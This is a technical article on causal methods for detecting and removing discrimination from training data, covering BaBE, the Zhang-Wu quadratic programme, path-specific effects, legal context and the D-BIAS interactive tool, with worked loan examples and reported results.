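Many variables are partly legitimate and partly a product of discrimination. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) gives the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test. It measures skill, but Black students are less likely than white students to pay for a second attempt, which usually raises the score. Girls score about 30 points below boys despite getting better grades. Another example is health spending, which many American healthcare systems use to identify patients who need help. Black patients spend less on care than equally sick white patients, so an algorithm that relies on spending underestimates their needs.

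BaBE, short for Bayesian Bias Elimination, treats such a variable as a biased measurement of a hidden legitimate quantity. The protected attribute may affect both. The method corrects its effect on the measurement and leaves its effect on the hidden quantity alone. It has four steps:

1. Find out from an outside source how the measurement behaves, that is, the probability of each score given a person's true level and group. Researchers could assess a small sample in depth, for example.
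2. Estimate how common each true level is in each group of the dataset. The algorithm, called expectation-maximization, starts by assuming that all levels are equally common and adjusts the estimate repeatedly to fit the observed scores better.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each true level is for a person with a given score and group.
4. Replace the decisions in the training data with decisions based on the likeliest true level. If no level reaches a probability of about 50%, use whether the person is more likely than not to be above the threshold.

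In the loan example, suppose that members of C=0 more often earn cash that payslips omit. The file correctly records 90% of high earners in C=1 but only 70% of those in C=0, and it records 10% of low earners in each group as high earners. It lists 60% of C=1 and 40% of C=0 as high earners, which implies true shares of 62.5% and 50%. At the lender's weight of 0.4, the true income difference justifies only 0.05 of the approval gap. The recorded difference seemed to justify 0.08, but 0.03 of that comes from faulty records.

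Correcting individual records is harder. An applicant with a low recorded income has a 25% chance of having a high true income in C=0 and a 16% chance in C=1. Both chances are below half, so BaBE would still classify both applicants as low-income. With only two income levels, the method corrects the group shares without changing anyone's classification. A score with many levels allows more correction of individual records.

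Binkyte and colleagues tested BaBE on simulated scores that understated one group's true level by 20% and overstated the other's by 2%. BaBE recovered the true levels more accurately than two existing repair methods and two regression models. Among people with the same true level, the groups received positive decisions at almost the same rate. They also used a US health survey of 8,243 people, treating age in years as a biased measurement of biological age. Among people with a biological age of 75 or more, BaBE brought the rates of positive decisions for Black and white people close together, while the two existing repair methods made little difference.

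The main difficulty is the first step, learning the bias. In the simulations, the researchers could learn it from data that included the true levels, which a lender would rarely have. Choosing the hidden quantity is another judgement about fairness. If worse schools have left one group with weaker skills, BaBE treats the difference in skills as legitimate. It also does not address wage discrimination, since an underpaid applicant really does have less money to repay a loan.

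### Whether race and sex are separate causes

All of these criteria assume that race and sex are distinct from postcode, income and department choice. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this assumption. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, whereas causal graphs require modularity, meaning that it must be possible in principle to change one mechanism without changing the others.

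Their analogy is Catholicism. Papal infallibility and Sunday Mass help make Catholicism what it is, so they are not effects of a separate thing called being Catholic. A graph that treated them as effects would imply that all Catholics could move their worship to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or any of the other effects of being Catholic.

The same reasoning applies to Berkeley. People associate mathematics with men, and on this view that association is part of what sex means. A dataset in which sex no longer affects department choice describes a society where sex means something else, so there is little reason to expect committees to respond to an applicant's sex as they did in 1973. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also question the value of asking how many women would get in if applicants reported a randomized sex, which is the question a surrogate value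 is used to answer.

They also argue on moral grounds that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because sex shapes so much else in people's lives. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nothing else in those people's lives depends on their earlobes. The graph treats the ways sex shapes people's lives as separate, downstream effects. They therefore want researchers to diagram what makes up a social category before debating which treatment of it is unfair.

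Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing theories of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position created by history and power, they doubt anyone can change it for one person while holding the rest of that person's life fixed. The theory that best fits the procedure treats race as a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated. They ask analysts to state which conception of race they use, whom they consulted about it, and what is lost by recording race as a single column.

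Defenders of causal models have usually replied by replacing race with a different cause. Greiner and Rubin use the decision-maker's perception of race, Sen and Wasow use the separate components of race, and Weinberger uses signals of race, such as a name. Experimenters can vary a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than résumés with Black-sounding ones. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on what the perception of race is either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also discuss the defenders' reply in a later article, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*.

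*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) keeps race itself as the cause, treating it as a higher-level description of more detailed facts, as red is of crimson and scarlet. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though changing the object's colour means changing its shade. Likewise, race can cause a rejection even if changing someone's race means changing the facts that constitute it. The analyst has to state which facts those are, and different ways of changing race must have at least approximately the same effect on the outcome.

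This answers the objection that race cannot be a cause, but it does not justify every edge. Mossé and colleagues put race and the facts that constitute it in separate models, with no causal arrow between them. If where people live is part of what race is, as some theories hold, then C→Z in the loan example is not a causal edge, so there is nothing to delete. C→Z can still be causal if race consists only of appearance and ancestry.

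The objection is weaker against deleting C→Y, which only changes how approvals depend on a category in the lender's file. Deleting C→Z requires a stronger assumption, because the new dataset combines the neighbourhoods of an unsegregated society with the approval rule of a lender in a segregated one. Nobody knows whether that lender would have used the same rule if society were unsegregated.

### The law in late 2026

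American and European law both distinguish explicit use of a protected characteristic from neutral criteria with unequal effects. The American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Zhang and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct path and disparate impact to indirect and spurious paths. Mossé and colleagues quote a 2020 US Supreme Court ruling on sex discrimination at work, which described a test that "directs us to change one thing at a time". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize this kind of comparison.

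Under US employment law, an employer may use a criterion with unequal effects (disparate impact) if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the employer has refused a less discriminatory alternative. Congress wrote this rule into statute in 1991. Federal enforcement has weakened since an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from its fair-lending rules, and the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds that December. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims in court, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws. Federal regulators now have less influence over whether an American lender must treat postcode as a redlining variable.

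EU directives prohibit a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive on race to a criterion based on neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters out of reach, six or seven metres up, in a mainly Roma district.

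The repair needs the protected column, and the law also limits access to it. US lenders may not ask for an applicant's race, except for mortgages and in a few other cases. Changing results because of race can itself be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. Whether this reasoning extends to repairing training data is unsettled.

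The EU's AI Act is more permissive. It lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Sex does not count as sensitive data, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to it. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's draft of those amendments also extended the permission to process sensitive data to other AI systems.

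## Removing path effects by rewriting the outcome's probability table

Once an analyst has classed postcode as a redlining variable and income as an admissible one, the rest of the repair is calculation. Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu introduced the approach in 2017 in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, and extended it in the later journal paper that the loan graph comes from. Their method normally rewrites only the outcome's probabilities and deletes no edges.

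### Measuring the effect along chosen paths

A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the protected attribute switches value along chosen paths only. Every other path behaves as if nothing had changed. For a set of paths π, the effect of switching from C=0 to C=1 is

SE(π) = P(Y=1 | do(C=1 along π, C=0 elsewhere)) − P(Y=1 | do(C=0))

The first term describes a hypothetical applicant who counts as a member of C=1 for some purposes and of C=0 for others. The calculation starts from the factorised distribution for group C=0, then replaces C=0 with C=1 in the probability table of each variable that comes directly after C on a chosen path.

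For the direct path, only the approval table changes:

direct effect = Σ P(Y=1 | C=1, z, i) × P(z, i | C=0) − P(Y=1 | C=0)

The sum runs over all combinations of postcode z and income i. In the loan example, the first term is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.45. Subtracting the actual approval rate of 0.35 gives a direct effect of 0.10.

For the path through postcode, only the postcode table changes:

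indirect effect = Σ P(Y=1 | C=0, z, i) × P(z | C=1) × P(i | C=0) − P(Y=1 | C=0)

The first term is now 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.50, so the effect is 0.15. Both results match the path-by-path division of the gap, but the formulas also work when the approval rule is not a plain sum.

Zhang and colleagues count an effect as discrimination if it exceeds a threshold τ, normally 0.05. Both effects in the loan example exceed it. They attribute the 0.05 figure to British sex-discrimination legislation, but the definition of discrimination in section 1 of the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* contains no percentage. It covers requirements that a "considerably smaller" proportion of women than of men can comply with.

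*A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2014) reports that the EU has no strict threshold either. American regulators use a ratio, and treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's as initial evidence of adverse impact. The two kinds of test can disagree. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 6% of another, the difference is below 0.05, but the ratio is one-third, well below four-fifths. The 0.05 threshold is best read as a convention, and it works poorly where positive outcomes are rare.

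### The quadratic programme

The removal algorithm changes only the outcome's probability table. The 2016 preprint of *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* justifies this on the grounds that a model trained on the file learns how the outcome depends on the other columns, which is exactly the relationship that table contains. The algorithm has four steps.

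1. Estimate the tables from the data and compute both effects. If neither exceeds τ, return the file unchanged.
2. Treat the outcome's table as unknown. In the loan example, it consists of eight approval probabilities, one for each combination of race, postcode and income.
3. Find the table that minimizes the squared distance between the new and old joint distributions, Σ [P′(v) − P(v)]², where v runs over all possible records. Both effects must be at most τ, whether the switch is from C=0 to C=1 or from C=1 to C=0.
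4. Combine the new table with the old ones and sample a new dataset from the result.

Step 3 is a quadratic programme, because the distance is quadratic in the unknowns and the limits are linear. It has a single best solution, which standard software finds quickly. A table that gives every applicant the same chance of approval satisfies the limits, so a solution always exists.

Solving the programme for the loan example with τ = 0.05 gives these approval probabilities:

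| Postcode | Income | C=0 before | C=0 after | C=1 before | C=1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfavoured | low | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| unfavoured | high | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| favoured | low | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| favoured | high | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both effects, measured from C=0 to C=1, are now exactly 0.05. But the approval rates are 0.328 for C=0 and 0.662 for C=1, so the demographic-parity gap is 0.334, wider than the original 0.33.

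The repair fails here because each effect depends on only part of the table. The effect through postcode, measured from C=0, is calculated from only the approval probabilities for C=0. The smallest change to the table that reduces this effect is to make a favoured postcode raise the chance of approval less for members of C=0, mainly by rejecting more of those who live in one. For members of C=1, a favoured postcode now raises the chance of approval more than it did before.

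The direct effect has a similar weakness. It averages over the circumstances of the C=0 group, 42% of whom have an unfavoured postcode and a low income. C=1 applicants in the same circumstances make up only 4% of all applicants. Cutting their approval probability from 0.20 to 0.06 therefore greatly lowers the measured effect but barely changes the joint distribution.

Zhang and colleagues impose the limits in both directions to prevent reverse discrimination, but the limits restrict only increases in the approval rate. Switching members of C=1 to C=0 in the repaired data changes their approval rate by −0.21 along the direct path and −0.19 through postcode, and both changes satisfy the limit because they are below 0.05. Under the original approval rule, the effects in the two directions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so limiting both would have limited their size. The programme can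 produce a table without that symmetry.

A simple correction is to require every effect to lie between −τ and τ in both directions. The next table compares the results with those of fully deleting C→Y and Z→Y, using surrogate values for race and postcode. Full deletion gives the approval rule 0.315 + 0.4I.

| Repair of the loan data | Approval rate, C=0 | Approval rate, C=1 | Gap | Squared distance |
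|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.350 | 0.680 | 0.330 | 0 |
| programme as published | 0.328 | 0.662 | 0.334 | 0.0008 |
| programme with limits on losses too | 0.414 | 0.631 | 0.217 | 0.0039 |
| full deletion of both edges | 0.475 | 0.555 | 0.080 | 0.0119 |

Full deletion needs no threshold and leaves only the part of the gap that income explains, but its squared distance from the original data is about three times that of the corrected programme. The programme's partial repair stays closer to the original data because it stops as soon as it meets the limits. It also limits the two effects separately, so a direct effect of 0.05 and an indirect effect of 0.05 can both remain.

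### Results on Adult and the Dutch census

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income data, with 48,842 records, and on the 2001 Dutch census, with 60,421. In both, sex was the protected attribute and marital status the redlining variable. The outcome was income in Adult and occupation in the Dutch data. Some combinations of values in Adult had too few records, so they reduced every column in that dataset to two values. They learned both graphs with the PC algorithm.

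They compared the method with three others. Disparate-impact removal alters the neutral columns so that nobody can predict the protected attribute from them. Local massaging changes some people's outcomes, and local preferential sampling changes how many records each subgroup has. They measured data distortion using chi-squared, a statistic that compares the number of records with each combination of values before and after the repair and is zero when those numbers stay the same.

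| Method | Adult, direct | Adult, indirect | Adult, chi-squared | Dutch, direct | Dutch, indirect | Dutch, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original data | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.001 | 0 |
| quadratic programme | 0.013 | 0.049 | 10,380 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 11,040 |
| disparate-impact removal | 0.001 | 0.050 | 49,640 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 46,040 |
| local massaging | −0.142 | 0.288 | 19,240 | −0.081 | 0.001 | 40,840 |
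| local preferential sampling | −0.142 | 0.174 | 12,920 | −0.100 | 0.001 | 17,420 |

Nearly all the measured discrimination in Adult was indirect, through marital status, while in the Dutch data it was direct. The quadratic programme brought the larger effect just below the threshold on both datasets. On Adult, massaging and preferential sampling left the indirect effect in place and offset it with direct discrimination in favour of women.

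Disparate-impact removal is the most informative comparison because it also reduced both effects on Adult to the threshold or below. However, it distorted the data more than four times as much as the quadratic programme did. Its repair-strength setting is not directly tied to τ, so Zhang and colleagues ran it several times and reported the result closest to the threshold. On the Dutch data, it removed the direct effect completely while the quadratic programme left it at 0.049, so some of the extra distortion there came from a stronger repair.

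The advantage over preferential sampling is less certain. The 2016 preprint reported a chi-squared of 16,200 for the quadratic programme on Adult, worse than the 12,920 for preferential sampling. The preprint gave the dataset's size as 65,123 records, which may explain part of the change in the quadratic programme's figure, although the figures for massaging and preferential sampling are the same in both versions. But preferential sampling barely changed the indirect effect, so its low distortion is not much of an advantage.

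The reported effects are a weak test of the repair, because the programme constrains the same quantities that the researchers then measured. The researchers reported each effect in only one direction and did not report the overall gap between men and women after the repair, so the results do not rule out the problem in the loan example. Classifiers trained on the repaired Dutch data still showed direct discrimination above the threshold.

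Raising the threshold reduced the distortion, but not by much:

| Threshold τ | Adult, indirect effect left | Adult, chi-squared | Dutch, direct effect left | Dutch, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.024 | 12,470 | 0.022 | 12,790 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 10,380 | 0.049 | 11,040 |
| 0.075 | 0.074 | 10,290 | 0.073 | 10,990 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 8,190 | 0.099 | 9,340 |

Raising τ from 0.025 to 0.1 on Adult halves the indirect effect that the programme has to remove, from 0.15 to 0.075. Since chi-squared depends on squared changes, it should fall to about a quarter of its earlier value, but it fell by only a third. This is probably because the algorithm samples a whole new dataset from the fitted graph, which distorts the data even where there is no discrimination to remove. Keeping the original records and redrawing only the outcomes would probably avoid much of this distortion.

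### When the data cannot give the indirect effect

Even with a correct graph, the indirect effect sometimes cannot be computed. Suppose income also affects postcode in the loan example, because richer applicants can afford higher rents. The analyst rejects every path through postcode, including C→I→Z→Y, but accepts C→I→Y. Both paths start with the edge from race to income.

Finding the effect through postcode requires two incomes for each member of C=0, and no dataset contains both. One is the income the person would have had as a member of C=1, which affects the postcode in the hypothetical situation. The other is the person's actual income, which the lender sees.

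Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that this pattern prevents a path-specific effect from being determined, even from controlled experiments. They also proved that it is the only obstacle when the noise terms are independent. They named the pattern the kite, after its shape. They called the variable where the paths separate, here income, a recanting witness because it has to take one value along one path and a different value along another, like a witness who changes their story.

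Their example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to give antibiotics, which affect survival. Researchers cannot isolate the part of AZT's effect that passes through antibiotics, because they would need to know whether the same patient would get pneumonia both with and without the drug. They can isolate the part that passes through painkillers, because in this graph headaches affect survival only by leading patients to take painkillers.

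A change to the loan example shows how much can depend on the missing information. Let the probability of a favoured postcode be 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.5I, which leaves each group's share of favoured postcodes unchanged. For members of C=0, let the approval probability be 0.1 with a low income, 0.5 with a high income and an unfavoured postcode, and 0.9 with a high income and a favoured postcode.

If everyone in C=0 with a high income would also have had one as a member of C=1, the effect through postcode is 0.064, above the threshold. If none of them would have had one, the effect is −0.016. Both populations produce identical data, so collecting more records cannot settle which figure is right.

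This problem does not arise under the original approval rule, where postcode and income contribute separately. The effect is then 0.15 however the incomes are paired, because only the averages matter. Avin and colleagues note that linear models in general do not have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to repair data with a kite. The cruder way is to delete edges into the outcome until no path through a redlining variable also passes through the witness. In the loan example, this means deleting Z→Y, which removes everything postcode contributes to the outcome. The programme then removes any remaining direct effect.

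The refined method calculates the highest and lowest values that the indirect effect could have. For the loan graph with an arrow from income to postcode, the upper bound is

Σ P(i | C=0) × max P(Y=1 | C=0, z, i) − P(Y=1 | C=0)

where the maximum is over postcodes z. The lower bound uses the minimum instead. With the original approval rule, the bounds are 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21 and 0.26 − 0.35 = −0.09, on either side of the true 0.15. They are wide because they amount to giving every member of C=0 a favoured postcode, or giving none of them one. They make no use of where members of C=1 actually live.

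An upper bound at or below τ in both directions rules out indirect discrimination, and a lower bound above τ in either direction establishes it. Anything else leaves the question open. On Adult, the kite did not arise with marital status as the redlining variable, but it did with each of five others:

| Redlining variable | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| education | −0.114 | 0.361 |
| occupation | −0.069 | 0.039 |
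| working hours | −0.027 | 0.072 |
| type of employer | −0.014 | 0.016 |
| relationship | −0.086 | 0.015 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no indirect discrimination through occupation, type of employer or relationship, and that it is uncertain whether there is any through education and working hours. The table covers only the switch from women to men. The effect through type of employer is small anywhere between its bounds. For occupation and relationship, the lower bounds allow an effect against men larger than 0.05 in size, so the conclusion also depends on the bounds for the opposite switch, which are not in the paper.

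To repair the data, the refined method runs the quadratic programme with upper bounds in place of the indirect effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that any table the crude method produces also satisfies the refined method's constraints, so the refined method never needs to change the original distribution more than the crude method does. With education as the redlining variable, the crude method removed the indirect effect entirely, with a chi-squared of 14,990. The refined method reduced the upper bound from 0.361 to 0.050, with a chi-squared of 11,060.

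### Ranking the edges before removing anything

Real cases often involve several protected attributes, some with more than two values. Equalizing one pair of groups can reopen a difference between another pair, so Zhang and colleagues put the limits for every pair into a single programme. Protecting combinations of attributes, such as race, sex and age group together, makes the number of limits grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

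Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran (2021), in *A Causal Approach for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal*, object to this growth. They also object to the threshold, because data that pass at one value of τ may fail at a smaller one. They mainly propose a four-step method for ranking the edges that leave a protected attribute, so that an agency with a limited budget can decide what to change in the world before it collects more data. In their example of bail decisions, an unfair edge from race to literacy might call for scholarships, while an unfair edge from race to the decision would point to a problem with the judges.

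1. Calculate each edge's flow, which converts the average direct effect along the edge into a positive number. In the loan example, the flow towards approval along C→Y is 0.525 for members of C=1 and 0.475 for members of C=0. An edge with no influence would have a flow of 0.5 for both.
2. Fit a model that predicts each variable's probabilities from the flows into it. An edge's unfairness is the average change in those predictions when its flow is set to zero, divided by the flow.
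3. Calculate how quickly an upper bound on the total effect of the protected attribute would fall if the edge became less unfair.
4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3, with weights that the agency chooses, to get the edge's priority.

The third step uses a bound because, in general, nobody can write the total effect as a function of the unfairness of individual edges. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that the total effect is zero if every edge leaving the protected attribute has zero unfairness. On a simulated bail graph with seven variables, lowering the bound lowered the total effect when all the edges were only slightly unfair. The relationship weakened as other edges became more unfair, so the ranking is least reliable where discrimination is widespread.

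They also propose a removal algorithm that minimizes total edge unfairness plus the squared distance from the original distribution. It has no threshold, but the relative weight of the two terms still affects how much unfairness remains. Their experiments cover the measures the algorithm relies on, but not how well it repairs a dataset.

Their total effect includes every path from the protected attribute, whereas Zhang and colleagues leave out the paths that the analyst accepts. In the loan example, the total effect would include the 0.08 that runs through income. An agency that considers income a legitimate reason to refuse a loan could find the edge from race to income on its list of priorities. Listing that edge may help a government that wants to reduce pay inequality, but a lender can do little to change how race affects income.

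## Deleting or weakening edges by hand and resimulating the affected columns

In D-BIAS, Ghai and Mueller's interactive tool, a person decides what to change, whereas the quadratic programme uses an optimiser to determine how the outcome's probabilities change. The user selects an edge in the causal graph and deletes it, or weakens or strengthens it with a slider. The tool then generates a new dataset and displays its fairness, accuracy and distortion. The edge can be anywhere in the graph, so a repair can change neutral variables such as postcode as well as the outcome.

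### The simulation equation

The tool first fits a linear equation to every column that has parents in the graph:

y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + ε

Here xᵢ are the parents, βᵢ are their weights and ε is a constant intercept. For a categorical column, such as marital status, the tool fits a multinomial logit model, which turns similar weighted sums into a probability for each category.

After the user changes an edge, the program computes new values from a longer equation:

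y = Σ αᵢβᵢxᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢrᵢ

The slider sets the scaling factor αᵢ. A value of 1 leaves the edge unchanged, 0.65 weakens it by 35%, 0 deletes it, and 2 doubles it. The surrogate value rᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the parent xᵢ.

Deleting C→Z in the loan example shows why the random term is necessary. Race (C) is the only cause of postcode (Z), and the equation for postcode is 0.3 + 0.5C. Without the random term, deleting the edge would leave 0.3 for every applicant, so the column would be useless for prediction. With the random term, the value is 0.3 + 0.5r, which varies between applicants but does not depend on race. It averages 0.55, the actual share of applicants in favoured postcodes.

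The average stays the same wherever the user sets the slider, because αβμ + (1 − α)βμ = βμ, where μ is the parent's mean. If the user weakens C→Y by half, the approval rule becomes

P(Y=1) = 0.1 + 0.05C + 0.05r + 0.3Z + 0.4I

The direct path then contributes 0.05 to the gap instead of 0.10, so the gap falls from 0.33 to 0.28. The overall approval rate stays at 0.515.

The program does not refit the other weights after a deletion. If it refitted approvals without race, the weights on postcode and income would absorb part of the direct discrimination, as they do when an analyst drops the race column.

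*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) gives a later version of the equation, in which r follows the distribution of the column being simulated instead of that of the severed parent. Suppose men work six more hours a week than women on average, and weekly hours have a standard deviation of 12. Deleting the edge from gender to hours adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3 hours under the 2022 equation, but 72 hours under the later one. Noise that large would obscure the influence of age and education on hours, so the 2022 equation is the better design.

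### Which columns change and why the program rescales them

The program generates the new dataset in four steps:

1. Refit the equation of any column to which the user has added an incoming edge.
2. Mark the column at the head of each changed edge, along with everything downstream of it.
3. Recompute the marked columns, causes before effects, and copy all the others from the original file.
4. Rescale the recomputed columns so that their distributions are close to the original ones.

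In the loan example, deleting C→Z changes postcodes and approvals but leaves incomes unchanged. Copying the unaffected columns avoids some of the distortion that Zhang and colleagues introduced by sampling an entire new file.

The last step is needed because the random term preserves a column's average but not its spread. If the user halves the strength of an edge, the real and random parts together have half the variance that the parent originally contributed, and if the user doubles it, they have five times that variance. For a numerical column, the program shifts and rescales the new values to match the original mean and standard deviation. For a categorical column, it repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to bring each category's share closer to the original, then gives each person the category with the highest score.

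In Ghai and Mueller's simulated hiring dataset of 4,000 candidates, deleting the edge from gender to university major raised the number of women with computer science degrees from 135 to 389 and lowered the number of men with them from 799 to 545. The total stayed at 934. Equalizing the groups meant giving some candidates degrees they did not have and taking degrees away from others.

The simulation leaves out the structural equations' noise terms, so its only noise comes from the edges the user changed. In the loan example, after the user cuts C→Y, applicants with a favoured postcode and a high income have an 85% chance of approval. A random draw would approve about 85 of every 100, but choosing the most likely outcome approves nearly all of them. This makes the new approvals much more predictable than the lender's real decisions.

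Moving the slider even slightly replaces the recorded values in every downstream column with fitted ones. Ghai and Mueller warn that the resulting modelling error can outweigh the effect of a small edit, such as weakening an edge by 5%.

### Repairing the Adult data

The main demonstration used the Adult sample and the corrected graph described earlier. In the sample, 31% of the 2,105 men and 12% of the 895 women earned more than $50,000. All four paths from gender to income were indirect.

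Ghai and Mueller deleted three edges:

- **Gender→marital status**, which two of the four paths shared. Most men in the sample were married and most women were single, which the researchers attributed to how the data had been sampled.
- **Gender→work class**, meaning the type of employer.
- **Gender→hours per week**.

They judged the last two to be socially undesirable. They kept the edge from hours to income because they considered it fair for people who work longer to earn more. In the repaired file, longer hours therefore still raise income, but gender no longer affects hours.

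The share of women earning above $50,000 rose from 12% to 21%, and the gap between men and women fell from 19 percentage points to 6. The share of men earning that much must have fallen from 31% to about 27%, since rescaling keeps the total number of high earners roughly constant.

The three deletions cut all four paths, yet a gap of 6 points remained. Ghai and Mueller suggest the file may lack some proxy variables, or linear equations may be too simple. But the program computes the new incomes only from columns in the file, so a missing variable cannot directly cause the gap. The gap more likely comes from the columns the program copied unchanged. For example, if the men in the sample were older and age raised income, the new incomes would still differ by gender even with no path left in the graph.

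A user can also make a partial repair by weakening some edges instead of deleting them. Ghai and Mueller deleted the edge to marital status but weakened the edge to work class by 25% and the edge to hours by 75%. The gap fell to 9 points, compared with 6 after the full repair. Distortion was 11% instead of 12%, probably because the program had to resimulate the same columns in both versions.

### Results on three datasets

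The next table compares the full repair with dropping the protected column. The protected attribute was gender in the hiring and Adult data and race in COMPAS. The false-negative rate is the share of actual positives that a model misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it labels positive. F1 measures how well a model identifies positives, and 1 is the best score. Gaps are in percentage points.

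| Measure | Hiring: column dropped | Hiring: repaired | Adult: column dropped | Adult: repaired | COMPAS: column dropped | COMPAS: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 77% | 82% | 75% | 67% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Gap in outcomes | 11.12 | 1.66 | 19.32 | 6.24 | 12.07 | 11.12 |
| Similar people with a different outcome | 19.09% | 12.93% | 17.92% | 4.80% | 33.90% | 2.19% |
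| Gap in accuracy | 4.14 | 2.99 | 14.35 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Gap in false-negative rate | 14.26 | 1.37 | 17.98 | 2.33 | 23.07 | 0.68 |
| Gap in false-positive rate | 6.82 | 3.63 | 22.53 | 1.90 | 16.89 | 1.55 |
| Data distortion | 0% | 6% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 13% |

Distortion here is the average difference between corresponding rows of the original and repaired files, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

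Ghai and Mueller describe the loss of accuracy as small, but accuracy is a weak measure on the Adult and hiring data, where most outcomes are negative. About 25% of the people in the Adult sample had high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate. On the hiring data, a model that rejected every candidate would be about 78% accurate, compared with 77% for the trained model both before and after debiasing. The F1 scores are more informative because such models would do badly on them. F1 fell on Adult and COMPAS but not on the hiring data.

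The researchers trained the models on repaired data and checked their predictions against the original outcomes. The description implies that the test records also had repaired features, because the cross-validation took only the outcome from the original file. A woman in the Adult test would therefore have had a simulated marital status and working hours but her real income. A lender or employer using the model would have only her real characteristics, so the table does not show how the model would treat her.

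The strangest results are from COMPAS, where the researchers deleted the edges from race to prior offences and from race to charge degree (the seriousness of the charge). The racial gap in recorded reoffending fell only from 12.07 to 11.12 points, yet the gaps in error rates almost vanished.

Age may explain why the outcome gap remained. The researchers had removed the edge between race and age while correcting the graph, but white defendants in the data were still older on average. The program copied the ages unchanged, so any effect of age on reoffending would have carried the racial difference in age into the new outcomes.

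The gaps in error rates are probably small because the noise is missing. With little noise, a model can learn the simulated outcomes almost perfectly. If the researchers measured error rates against those outcomes, both groups would have error rates near zero, so the gap would also be near zero. The paper uses the original outcomes to measure accuracy and F1 but does not specify which outcomes it uses for the error-rate gaps. If it uses the original outcomes there too, error rates this similar at 63% accuracy would put the groups' predictions only about 3 or 4 points apart, even though the model learned from outcomes that differed by 11 points.

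The row on similar people, which gives the average percentage of a person's nearest neighbours in the data who have a different outcome, fits this explanation. The figure fell to 4.80% on Adult and 2.19% on COMPAS, where the researchers did not change any edge into the outcome, so the program added no noise to the outcome. It fell only to 12.93% on the hiring data, where they deleted the edge from gender to getting the job, so the program did add noise. The figures on Adult and COMPAS may be low largely because the simulation makes outcomes too predictable.

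The hiring results are the best evidence for the method, because the researchers generated the data and knew the true graph. Deleting the direct edge from gender to the job reduced the gap in hiring from 11 points to 6. Deleting the edge from gender to major reduced it to about 1.

### Making the bias worse

A user can also increase bias with the same controls. Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the edges from gender to marital status and from marital status to income in the Adult data. The share of women with high incomes fell to 1%, the share of men rose to 38%, and the gap widened from 19 points to 37. In the hiring data, doubling the strength of the edges from gender to the job and to major widened the gap from 11 points to 27.

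Small changes to several edges on the same path can have a large combined effect. In a linear model, a path's contribution is the product of its edge weights, so doubling the weights of two edges on the path quadruples its contribution.

Strengthening an edge also has legitimate uses, though nothing in the program distinguishes them from prejudiced ones. For example, an employer that has decided to value experience more could strengthen the edge from work experience to getting the job, then train an ordinary model on the resimulated data.

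Ghai and Mueller recommend choosing users carefully and checking the log, which highlights every edge that the user added, deleted, weakened or strengthened during the repair. The log helps only if whoever receives the dataset also receives it. It covers only the repair stage, so it misses an unfair edge that a user removes earlier, while supposedly correcting the graph. Removing the edge then leaves the discrimination in the data and takes its path off the list of paths.

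### How people use these tools

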